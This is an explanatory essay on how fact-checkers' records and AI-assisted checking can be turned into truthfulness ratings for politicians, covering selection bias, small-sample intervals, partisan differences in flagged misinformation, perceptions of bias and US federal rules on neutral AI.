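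When fact-checkers really disagree, the reason is often short enough for a model to include in its answer. A user who hears only that Snopes rated the Carson claim Mostly True and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False will probably conclude that fact-checking is arbitrary. If the model explains that Carson's column said "anyone", and that the two sites disagree about whether he meant only immigrants, the user can read the line and decide what he meant.

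Likewise, in the attributed record about Senator X, the six Half True rulings are the ones a second organization would be most likely to grade differently, and some of the Mostly False rulings are almost as likely to change. For example, the senator claimed that the education bill would cut school funding in half. Any editor would have found that the cut was 12 percent, but could have rated the claim either False or Mostly False, depending on how much credit they gave for the cut being real.

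## Turning checked statements into a score for a person

Suppose every ruling on Senator X is correct, and any other fact-checker would have given the same grades. The running total could still badly mislead readers about how often the senator says false things, because it covers only the statements that somebody decided to check.

### PolitiFact's scorecards

PolitiFact still publishes its totals. In August 2026, PolitiFact's *Donald Trump* page listed 1,174 rulings:

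| Ruling | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 36 | 3.1% |
| Mostly True | 87 | 7.4% |
| Half True | 135 | 11.5% |
| Mostly False | 225 | 19.2% |
| False | 462 | 39.4% |
| Pants on Fire | 229 | 19.5% |

PolitiFact also keeps scorecards for topics. Its *2026 Midterms* page, which includes statements from as late as October 2026, has 96 rulings, 68 of them Mostly False or worse.

PolitiFact's editors have given different accounts of what such totals mean. In a 2009 television interview quoted by Smart Politics, Bill Adair compared them to the back of a baseball card and said they let people see how often President Obama was right. In *Pundits fare poorly on the Truth-O-Meter*, Adair (2011) warned that the staff choose claims by news judgment, but added that "we believe the patterns are revealing." Angie Holan was more careful in a 2015 New York Times article, quoted by Econlib (2015), where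 she wrote that the ratings are "not intended to be statistically representative but to show trends over time".

The baseball comparison doesn't work, because a batting average counts every official at-bat, while a scorecard counts mostly statements that looked false to the staff who chose them. PolitiFact also uses its totals to compare people, as in the headline *Donald Trump, the least accurate politician we've ever covered* (Ramirez Uribe, 2022). The headline may well be right, but the totals prove it only if the staff choose statements the same way for every politician.

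### Two equally truthful speakers

Fact-checkers look for doubtful claims, so the share of claims they rate true is lower than the share of public statements that are true. Lee and colleagues found that only 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 28.65 percent of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. If Snopes covers one speaker and PolitiFact covers another who is equally accurate, the first could easily end up with a better record.

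The same thing can happen within one organization. In a hypothetical year, two speakers each make 1,000 checkable statements, 50 of them false. A fact-checker whose verdicts are all correct examines half of each speaker's false statements, but 2 percent of the first speaker's true statements and 6 percent of the second's.

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| False statements checked | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
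| True statements checked | 19 of 950 | 57 of 950 |
| Total checked | 44 | 82 |
| **Share of the record that is false** | **57%** | **30%** |
| **Share of all statements that are false** | **5%** | **5%** |

The first speaker looks almost twice as bad, though they are equally truthful. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of false statements divided by the number of true ones:

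odds in the record = odds in everything the speaker said × (s_F / s_T)

Here s_F is the share of false statements that the fact-checker examines, and s_T is the share of true ones. The ratio s_F / s_T is 25 for the first speaker and about 8.3 for the second. If the second speaker had made 120 false statements instead of 50, 53 percent of that speaker's checked statements would have been false. The second speaker would then have been wrong more than twice as often as the first but still have had the better record.

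The two rates could differ for innocent reasons. One senator may like surprising statistics that turn out to be right, so fact-checkers keep looking them up, while another's true statements are too dull for anyone to check. If a fact-checker published both rates for each speaker, anyone could correct the distortion by dividing the number of checked statements of each kind by the rate for that kind. For the first speaker, 25 / 0.5 is 50 false statements and 19 / 0.02 is 950 true ones. But to calculate the rates, the fact-checker would have to check all the statements its staff had passed over.

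### Percent of what?

Journalists often forget that the percentages cover only checked statements. The Week's *PolitiFact finds that only 1 percent of the things Donald Trump says* reported 1 percent of PolitiFact's rulings as 1 percent of "the statements Donald Trump makes", though it also raised the question of how PolitiFact picks them. Current Affairs found the same mistake in Harper's, where the novelist Martin Amis wrote that Trump lies more than 90 percent of the time. Current Affairs gave the example of a hypothetical speech that is 99 percent truisms and includes one outrageous lie, which would leave the speaker with a 100 percent false record if PolitiFact checked only the lie.

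Current Affairs also rejected the fallback argument that comparisons still work because selection affects everyone equally. If two candidates tell the same number of lies but one candidate's are easier to notice, fact-checkers will check more of that candidate's lies.

Eric Ostermeier had raised this problem at Smart Politics in 2011. He counted 511 statements that PolitiFact graded between January 2010 and January 2011, including 191 by Republican current and former officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. PolitiFact rated 39 percent of these Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12 percent of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier wanted PolitiFact either to show that Republicans lie more or to explain why it doesn't matter that its coverage suggests they do. Readers commented that he hadn't produced any Democratic falsehoods that PolitiFact had ignored.

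If officeholders from both parties were equally accurate and the grades were right, the formula above implies that the ratio s_F / s_T would have to be about 4.5 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats to produce this gap. That is a large difference, bigger than the threefold one between the two imaginary speakers. But Ostermeier's data don't cover the statements PolitiFact passed over, so they can't rule it out.

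PolitiFact's better defense doesn't rely on percentages. *What PolitiFact learned in 1,000 fact-checks of Donald Trump* (Sherman, Abels and colleagues, 2024) describes part of the job as documenting statements for the historical record. The record holds up well as a description. Trump has 916 rulings of Mostly False or worse, each with its evidence, and he made those statements however PolitiFact chose which ones to check. The count is a minimum, and for Trump it is high. A senator with nine such rulings could be either a habitual liar or unusually careful, because nine is also only a minimum.

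### Ten rulings are very few

Most politicians have a record more like the senator's than Trump's. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Members averaged 0.38 checks a year. Most had none, and 20 percent of members accounted for 90 percent of the checks. Bernie Sanders had more checks than all the members from 22 states combined.

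Local news organizations also leave most politicians unchecked. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2023) found that state and local fact-checkers had checked 33 of 435 US representatives, 16 of 100 senators and 47 of 7,386 state legislators.

Small numbers would be a problem even without selection. Suppose a fact-checker draws ten of a senator's statements at random and finds four of them false. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values for the senator's true rate is the Wilson interval:

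(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found false, n is the number of statements, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent. The senator could be wrong one time in six or two times in three. Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly:

| False verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
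| 16 of 40 | 26% to 55% |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 160 of 400 | 35% to 45% |

Critics of fact-checking sometimes ignore this too. *Zero Lies!* (2026), from NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media, counted PolitiFact's ratings of officials in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 22 of 32 rulings on Republicans were Mostly False or worse, but none of 11 on Democrats. Its headline was that PolitiFact "implies the Democrats NEVER mangle a fact". Even if those 11 statements had been a random sample, zero would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. NewsBusters made the same mistake as The Week, for the opposite purpose, by reading the tally as a claim about everything Democrats say.

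### What should count, and how much?

Even someone with a perfect list of a senator's statements would have to decide how to add them up.

A person's score can change greatly depending on whether repeated statements are counted. Suppose a senator makes 100 different claims, five of them false, and then repeats one of the false ones another 100 times. Five percent of the senator's claims are false, but so are 105 of the 200 statements, or about 53 percent. A voter who wants to know how likely the senator's next statement is to be false needs the higher figure, while someone judging how well the senator knows the facts needs the lower one. Many entries in the Washington Post's Trump database are repeats, so the number of different falsehoods is smaller than its total.

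Counting repeats also magnifies mistakes by the fact-checker, since one wrong verdict on a slogan would count 100 times. It is better to report the number of different false claims and separately list the ones the senator kept using after a correction.

A score should also account for importance, since getting the date of a vote wrong shouldn't count as much as falsely claiming that a vaccine kills children. PolitiFact partly deals with this by choosing significant statements, and a defender could argue that its totals measure accuracy where accuracy matters. But when PolitiFact chooses statements, it also considers whether they seem misleading or sound wrong, according to its *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*. The total doesn't show how much of a bad record comes from choosing important statements and how much from choosing suspicious ones.

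A random sample would instead make nearly everyone look honest, because it would include many statements like "My father was in real estate", Current Affairs's example of something PolitiFact leaves out. A fair compromise is to decide in advance which kinds of statements count as important and sample only from those.

Career totals also hide changes over time. By September 2020, PolitiFact had rated 618 of 853 Trump statements Mostly False or worse, or 72 percent, according to Jacobson (2020), *How has Donald Trump fared on the Truth-O-Meter?* By August 2026, the total was 916 of 1,174, or 78 percent. Subtracting the earlier counts shows that 298 of the 321 later rulings, or 93 percent, were Mostly False or worse, though the career figure rose only about six points.

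Trump may have become less accurate, or PolitiFact may have become more selective about what it checks. In 2011, 37 percent of its national rulings were True or Mostly True, compared with the 10.95 percent that Lee and colleagues found for 2016 to 2022. Their figure covers all of PolitiFact's articles, including checks of viral posts, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on Holan's claim that the ratings show trends over time, because changes in what the staff choose to check could also produce a trend.

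Ratings also vary with topic and setting. In Adair's 2011 figures, PolitiFact rated 33 percent of statements about the environment False, compared with 21 percent overall. Sherman and colleagues report that Trump's median rating was False but reached the Half True range for his State of the Union addresses, which are prepared speeches.

Suppose Senator X is wrong in 60 percent of statements about the budget and 5 percent of statements about roads. If four-fifths of the senator's statements one year are about the budget and the rest are about roads, 49 percent will be false. If those proportions are reversed the next year, the figure falls to 16 percent, even though the senator is no more accurate on either subject. Rating each topic separately avoids this problem, but each rating is then based on fewer statements.

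### The most truthful group was comedians

*True or false*, from the Reynolds Journalism Institute at the University of Missouri, ran into most of these problems. It used PolitiFact data from February 2017 to score 538 people and organizations with at least four rulings each. True was worth 1, Mostly True 0.75, Half True 0.5, Mostly False 0.25, False 0 and Pants on Fire −0.1. Each score was the average of these values.

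Comedians scored highest at 0.64, followed by print journalists at 0.63. Talk radio scored 0.19 and social media 0.13. The article advised readers to "heed comedians" and ignore talk radio.

RJI published its weights, its minimum number of rulings and its spreadsheet, which is more than most people who cite these figures do. But the advice doesn't follow from the data. Chain emails scored 0.03 on 178 rulings, but readers suggest many of the claims PolitiFact checks, and they presumably forward the emails they find suspicious. Mitch Daniels, a budget director under George W. Bush, scored −0.03, worse than chain emails, based on four rulings. The group averages count each person equally, so someone with four rulings affects a group's average as much as Barack Obama does with 596.

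The choice of weights is also subjective. Senator X's 20 PolitiFact rulings average 0.53 with the values Mosleh and Rand used for their falsity scores, but 0.42 with RJI's. Reporting that PolitiFact's rulings on comedians were more favorable than its rulings on talk radio hosts would have been fair, but telling readers whom to believe goes well beyond that.

### Drawing the statements at random

Random sampling, which Forethought's reliability tracker would use, solves the selection problem by making s_F and s_T equal. The odds in the sample then match the odds in everything the speaker said, apart from chance. To sample properly, a fact-checker would collect a politician's public statements from a fixed list of sources, such as floor speeches, interviews and posts, and pick out the checkable claims using a rule written beforehand. The fact-checker would then draw a random sample of those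 claims and remove the names before anyone judges them. The published rating should include an interval and the claims that nobody could settle.

Some proposals are simpler. Current Affairs suggested checking every statistic a candidate cites and reporting the share that are right. Greene and colleagues propose that fact-checkers also check claims by a random sample of representatives, balanced by state and seniority, and document which statements they considered. This would spread fact-checkers' attention more evenly across representatives, but rating one of them would also require sampling that person's statements.

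Hiding the speaker's name can keep a checker's opinion of the speaker from affecting the grade. It won't always work, because a phrase like "when I was governor" narrows down who the speaker could be, and many quotes are famous enough to recognize. It also conflicts with PolitiFact's practice of first asking the speaker for evidence. To address this conflict, one staff member could collect the evidence and remove the name before another gives the verdict.

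The main obstacle has been the work of checking enough statements. Glenn Kessler told Sherman and colleagues that compiling the Post's Trump database was "exhausting", and the Post limited later efforts to a new president's first 100 days. Even that database included no true statements, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. PolitiFact published about 1,600 checks a year between 2016 and 2022, by Lee and colleagues' count. At that pace, checking 400 statements by each of the 535 members of Congress would take more than 130 years.

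### Can AI make this affordable?

An automated fact-checker called truth-bot (2026) has tried to check nearly every factual claim in a speech, one speech at a time. It sorts every sentence, sets aside opinions and pleasantries, and searches the web for evidence on each remaining claim. According to truth-bot's description, one language model proposes a verdict and a second, from another company, judges the same evidence. If the two disagree, a third decides. The software withholds the speaker's name from the models and excludes fact-checking sites from the evidence.

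In August 2026 it processed Obama's 2014 State of the Union address and found 96 claims to check. It rated 69 true, 4 misleading and 1 false, and left 22 undecided. The headline figure, "93% True", is 69 out of the 74 decided claims. Even if every verdict is right, the share of all 96 claims that are true could be from 72 to 95 percent, depending on how many of the undecided ones are true.

Obama's median rating from PolitiFact, by contrast, is Half True. Some of the difference must come from counting the ordinary true statements that PolitiFact skips, and some from the setting, since aides vet a State of the Union address line by line. Because of that vetting, the 93 percent describes the speech rather than Obama's general truthfulness. So far, no published rating of a politician seems to be based on a random sample of everything the person said in public.

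The number of claims to check is no longer much of an obstacle. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, includes accuracy scores for all 12,681 claims extracted from 1,448 conversations. The scores run from 0 to 100, and 4.3 percent of the claims scored 50 or below. More than half of those scored exactly 50, so lowering the cutoff by one point would have cut the error rate to 2.1 percent.

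A bigger problem is that most statements in a random sample are true, so even a checker that rarely misjudges true statements can flag more of them than false ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, on claims that PolitiFact had rated. At one setting, the model recognized 92.3 percent of the false and mostly false claims but only 52.2 percent of the true and mostly true ones. If a speaker made 1,000 statements and 50 were false, a checker with those error rates would catch 46 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 454 true ones. It would rate about 50 percent of the speaker's statements false, when the real figure is 5 percent.

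That is probably too pessimistic, because PolitiFact checks true claims only when they sound doubtful, and a model should do better on ordinary facts. But even if the model wrongly flagged only 5 percent of true statements, the speaker's measured error rate would be 9 percent, nearly double the real one.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models did well when they could consult a database of existing fact-checks, and recommended caution about using chatbots without one. Such a database would be little help in checking a random sample of a person's statements, since no fact-checker would have looked at most of them.

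For now, people would still have to do part of the work, such as checking everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes. With 1,000 statements and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would check about 94 flagged statements and perhaps 100 unflagged ones, which is about six weeks of PolitiFact's output at its 2016–2022 pace. A news organization could do that for a president or a few Senate candidates, but not for 7,386 state legislators.

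## Differences between parties and the perception of bias

Suppose a news organization uses an AI model to rate the truthfulness of every Senate candidate. It samples their statements at random, hides the names, and has people check whatever the model flags. Overall, one party's candidates get worse ratings. That party calls the ratings biased, and the organization replies that it used the same rules for everyone. They have different ideas of fairness.

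An *equal standard* means applying the same test to every speaker, whatever ratings result. An *equal outcome* means the average ratings are the same for each political side. If one side makes more false statements, a reasonably accurate checker can't achieve both.

### One checker, two totals

Take two parties with 100 checked statements each. Party A made 40 false ones and Party B made 20. The checker gets 10 percent of its verdicts wrong, for both parties and in both directions:

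| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 40 | 20 |
| False statements flagged | 36 | 18 |
| True statements | 60 | 80 |
| True statements wrongly flagged | 6 | 8 |
| **Total flagged** | **42** | **26** |

To bring Party B up to 42 flags, the checker would have to wrongly flag 24 of that party's 80 true statements, raising the rate from 10 percent to 30 percent. To bring Party A down to 26, it would have to miss half of that party's false statements. Either way, it would treat the same mistake differently depending on who made it.

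Party B also has a complaint. Eight of the 26 flags on its statements are wrong, or 31 percent, compared with 14 percent of the flags on Party A's. The checker has the same error rate for both parties, but Party B makes more true statements, so more of them are wrongly flagged. A more accurate checker wouldn't calm the dispute, because at an error rate of 1 percent it would flag about 40 of Party A's statements and 21 of Party B's, which is a bigger gap.

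Lopsided totals don't show that the standard was equal, either. If each party had made 30 false statements, a checker who caught all of Party A's and wrongly flagged 12 others would also reach 42. The same checker could reach 26 for Party B by catching 24 and wrongly flagging 2. The gap that Smart Politics found in PolitiFact's rulings, 39 percent against 12 percent, is consistent with either an equal or an unequal standard. Someone would have to review the individual verdicts, or find out by other means how accurate each party is, to determine which was applied.

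### Do the parties differ?

In an October 2024 Nature study, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues investigated complaints that Twitter punished conservatives more. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a Trump hashtag and half with a Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

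The researchers then looked at what these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, including mainstream, highly partisan and fake news outlets. Users in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

Fact-checkers might dislike conservative outlets, so the researchers also collected ratings from groups of laypeople with both parties equally represented. The result was about the same, and according to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, it held even when only Republicans did the rating. Liberal bias among the raters can't easily explain this, though laypeople may rate a site lower just because they have never heard of it.

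Rating websites is still a crude way to measure false claims, because unreliable sites publish plenty of true stories and most posts don't link to anything. A later study by Mosleh, David Rand and Thomas Renault instead used corrections of individual posts on X. Under X's Community Notes, users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

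Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analyzed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024:

| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those notes that users rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |

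Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. Counting only helpful notes matters because people also write notes out of political annoyance. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in this period, but only 13 reached helpful status.

Renault and colleagues considered two ways the imbalance could arise without Republicans posting more misleading content. The first is that Republicans post more overall, but in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more. The second is that Democrats write most of the notes. In that case, the requirement for agreement across political lines should have reduced the imbalance, but Republicans' posts received 60 percent of proposed notes and 70 percent of those rated helpful. This argument is good but not conclusive. If users mostly write notes on the other side's posts, and Democrats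 write better-sourced notes, notes on Republicans' posts would be rated helpful more often for that reason.

These studies mostly cover ordinary users, but people ask chatbots about politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examines politicians themselves. According to one of the two databases of site quality it uses, the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent. In the later period the Republican share was more than 30 times the Democratic one, but almost nine in ten of the Republicans' links still went to other sites.

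Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that American conservatives shared more misinformation online than liberals did between 2016 and 2024. The difference appears whether the judges are professional fact-checkers, mixed panels, Republican panels or X users.

### Reasons for caution

The evidence is weaker on how large the difference is, and on why it exists.

One problem is who chooses the claims to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) analyzed 15 years of statements checked by Snopes and PolitiFact and found political asymmetries in which statements they chose. The study couldn't determine whether these came from the organizations' preferences or from one side producing more falsehoods, because nobody has a list of all the misinformation in circulation. On X, thousands of users choose instead of a few editors, but they can only write notes on posts they see,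 and they probably see popular, infuriating posts most.

The measured difference between parties also depends on the subject. *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, a study of the Covid pandemic, suggests that earlier findings about conservatives may owe more to the issues researchers chose than to innate differences between the groups. When an issue becomes political and most of the falsehoods about it align with one party's views, that party's supporters will look more gullible. The Community Notes data partly support this. Republicans wrote 82 percent of the health posts with helpful notes (a ratio of about 4.5 to 1), but 64 percent of those about the economy (about 1.8 to 1). They wrote more of the posts with helpful notes than Democrats did on every subject, though, so the choice of subject affects the size of the gap more than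 its direction.

The ratio also depends on who counts as a Republican. X users don't register their party, so Renault and colleagues inferred it from the accounts each user followed. They used two methods and, when the two disagreed, had a language model read the user's recent posts. The ratio was 1.7 with only the first method and 2.1 with only the second. The second method places users on a scale from −2.5 (very liberal) to 2.5 (very conservative) and classifies everyone at 1 or below as a Democrat, so it must count some mild conservatives as Democrats. The check on how much each party posts used only the first method, so 1.7 is the fairest figure to compare with it.

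*Friends as Sensors* (2026) offers a more charitable explanation, that users on both sides share news that suits their politics, but the right has worse outlets to choose from. It found that, in a random sample of tweets, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100 for quality, while the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. One company, NewsGuard, supplied both the quality scores and the political labels, so anyone who distrusts NewsGuard has reason to distrust both. If this explanation is right, the gap could close or reverse as outlets change, without anybody becoming more honest.

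The gap also varies by country. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022), an earlier version of the study of politicians' links, found that mainstream conservative politicians in Germany and Britain shared news of only slightly lower quality than their opponents on the left did, and found no sign that the difference was growing. Mosleh and colleagues found similar associations in seven other datasets, with people from 16 countries, so the pattern isn't purely American. But a model that applied the American gap to a German politician would make an error.

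Rand himself warns that the Nature study covers a particular period and that the Twitter users in it don't represent Americans in general. The Community Notes data end in June 2024, and the share of X's users who are Republicans has risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the company.

None of this helps much in rating Senator X. A party average is weak evidence about someone whose own statements are available, and lowering the senator's rating because of it would break the equal standard. A Republican senator who checks every figure shouldn't lose points for links that other Republicans shared.

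### Who thinks fact-checkers are biased?

Surveys can show whether people think fact-checkers are biased, but not whether the fact-checkers actually are. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats...* (Walker and Gottfried, 2019), 70 percent of Republicans considered fact-checkers one-sided, compared with 29 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of independents. Larger shares of both parties, 89 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats, said the news media in general took sides.

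A year later, Pew asked about social media companies labeling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. About 73 percent of Democrats approved and 71 percent of Republicans disapproved, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020).

In a 2023 survey by Rand and colleagues, majorities of both parties (65 percent of Republicans and 93 percent of Democrats) wanted platforms to try to reduce harmful misinformation. MIT Sloan reports that overall support for warning labels from independent fact-checkers was about as high. A study of the 2014 campaign, described by the American Press Institute, found that the partisan gap came more from Democrats liking fact-checking than from Republicans disliking it.

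Fact-checkers can also influence people who distrust them. Rand and Cameron Martel found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27 percent overall, and by 13 percent among people who said they distrusted fact-checkers.

An experiment in Argentina suggests that fact-checking itself causes some of the perceived bias, even when the verdicts are correct. Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025), in *The fact-checking dilemma*, showed 5,757 people real tweets about the number of Covid cases during the 2021 election, when the pandemic was politically divisive. They followed each tweet with a fact-check that correctly confirmed or refuted it. The fact-checks improved the fact-checker's reputation but also led people to see it as ideologically biased.

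Sharing probably makes this worse. *Doubt the Messenger* (Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, found that people were more willing to share fact-checks that agreed with their views. Someone who sees fact-checks mainly when friends share them will therefore get a slanted selection, even from an organization that rules against both sides equally often.

It is unclear whether people would see an AI fact-checker as fairer than a human one. Researchers know far less about public opinion of AI fact-checking tools than about opinion of human fact-checkers, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Most recent evidence concerns what people do rather than whom they say they trust.

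The most relevant experiment, reported in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts had labels attributed to an AI, to Community Notes or to independent fact-checkers. The AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts the most, while labels from independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference. Taken together, the labels reduced engagement by only 1.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 57.5 percent. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but the experiment measured engagement rather than perceived bias, and it included no Democrats.

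X began letting AI accounts write Community Notes in late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that users rated 18.0 percent of the AI accounts' notes helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9 percent of notes written by people. The higher rate could mean that people on both sides accept corrections from AI, or that the AI accounts chose easier posts to correct.

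There is slight evidence that people initially see AI as less partisan than human fact-checkers. I don't expect that to last once a popular chatbot publicly rates one party's leaders well below the other's. The evidence also doesn't show whether the ratings are fair, including whether Grok or Perplexity is harder on one party's posts.

### Meta drops its fact-checkers

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. He apologized for "too many mistakes and too much censorship", as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts. He argued in part that the fact-checkers had been biased against the right.

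The evidence available at the time couldn't settle whether Meta's fact-checkers had been politically biased. The Nature study shows that a fair policy would still penalize conservatives more, so the imbalance Zuckerberg's critics complained about doesn't demonstrate bias. The study doesn't clear the fact-checkers either, because it acknowledges that platforms could have been biased on top of the difference in users' behavior. Finding out would have required auditing a sample of the fact-checkers' choices and verdicts, but Meta changed the system instead.

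The change was unlikely to make outcomes more equal between the parties, if that was the aim. Renault and colleagues point out that users' notes on X also flag Republicans more than Democrats. But the new system may be easier to defend, because nobody can blame a small group of professionals. In research that Glauser describes, Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to laypeople, but found panels of laypeople at least as trustworthy as experts if the panels were large, talked things over and had equal numbers from each side.

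However, a note appears only when people who usually disagree with each other approve it, so a correct note about a bitterly partisan falsehood may never appear. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of X's notes by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarizing subjects, and that it often responds slowly. Users are most likely to want help with a politician's claim when the subject is polarizing.

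Rand thinks the main problem with professional fact-checking was capacity rather than bias. One of Meta's central partners could review only about 125 stories a month at its peak. AI could fix the capacity problem, but not the perception of bias. Meta's program ended without anyone having shown that its verdicts were unfair, and a developer's ratings of politicians could end the same way.

### What the US government requires of the AI it buys

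Developers who sell to the federal government have a further reason to worry about looking partisan. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A December memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explained how agencies should carry it out.

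The memo sets out two principles for language models that agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* means giving truthful answers to factual questions, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

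Agencies must write these principles into new contracts. At a minimum, they must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way for users to report violations. They may also request more, such as system prompts and the results of the vendor's own political-bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

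Departments have been adding this to their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance in May, and Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department sent a memo to its acquisition leaders in October.

The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has changed the wording several times. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the June draft dropped this qualifier, so contractors had to ensure compliance. The final version is softer, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, and asks for "reasonable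 efforts" to make the model answer factually.

But the government can still test a model for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

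Neither the memo nor Will's account of the clause mentions ratings of politicians, or any requirement that the parties' ratings be equal. Rating politicians of every party by the same standard seems to satisfy both principles. Adjusting the ratings until the parties matched would arguably violate both, because the developer would be intentionally building a partisan judgment into the model and making its answers less accurate.

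"Bias" has no agreed measure, and the agency decides whether a model is biased. An official who sees that a model rates the president's party lower may regard this as proof of bias, and a developer would find it hard to win that argument with a large customer that can suspend the product at any time. The rules cover only what the government buys, not the answers ordinary users get. Still, a developer that sells the same model to both has an obvious commercial reason to make it avoid judging politicians for either.

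### Publish, explain or avoid

If a fair process gives lopsided results, the developer could publish the party totals alone, publish them with an explanation, or have the model avoid comparing the parties.

Publishing each party's average lets anyone look for mistakes, including the party that did worse. It also avoids an embarrassing discovery later, since an outsider could work out the averages by asking the chatbot about all 535 members of Congress. But the averages alone are easy to misuse. If 40 percent of one party's checked statements are false and 20 percent of the other's, some readers will distrust everyone in the first party, including a senator who is wrong 10 percent of the time. Critics will also treat the gap itself as proof of bias. NewsBusters' *PolitiFact Angrily Obsesses Over Trump on 'Fact Checks,' Goes Soft on Biden* (2020) did this with PolitiFact's record for 2017 and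 2018, when the site rated 209 of 297 Trump statements Mostly False or worse. That count alone doesn't show whether the cause was PolitiFact's bias or Trump's inaccuracy.

An explanation can head off some of this. If a user asks which party's politicians say more false things, a model might answer:

Nobody has measured how the parties differ in truthfulness across everything politicians say. In one study, about 11 percent of Republican politicians' links went to untrustworthy websites in 2020–2022, compared with less than 1 percent of Democrats'. On X, correction notes that users of differing views found helpful appeared about twice as often on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', but most of the people posting weren't politicians. In Germany and Britain, the gap between left and right was small. These are averages, so they don't show whether a particular senator is reliable.

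Some evidence suggests that giving reasons works on both sides. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared notes that gave context with simple flags from experts. For misleading posts that suited the reader's own politics, replacing a flag with a note made Trump supporters rate the post as more misleading by 4.5 percentage points, and Biden supporters by 2.4. These gains are modest, and they may not come from the added context alone, because the notes and flags were also written by different people.

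Caveats add length, and a developer may include them when the results embarrass one party but leave them out when the results embarrass the other. That would bring back a double standard in how the results are explained. Writing the caveats before seeing the results would prevent this.

Most chatbots already avoid comparing the parties. When Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots a quiz that asked them to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all either gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. The exception was the chatbot from Gab, a conservative social network, which gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. The question was about general opinion of the parties, so 50 for both is a reasonable way to express no preference. If the question were about truthfulness, equal ratings would be a factual claim that the parties are equally accurate, which the evidence doesn't support.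 A model that won't compare the parties should decline openly rather than give them equal ratings.

It is reasonable for an AI system to decline to compare the parties when someone asks about one senator, because the senator's own record is enough to answer the question and the party's average would only bias the answer. Declining is much harder to justify when the user asks about the parties directly, since relevant research exists and withholding it creates the false balance that journalists worry about.

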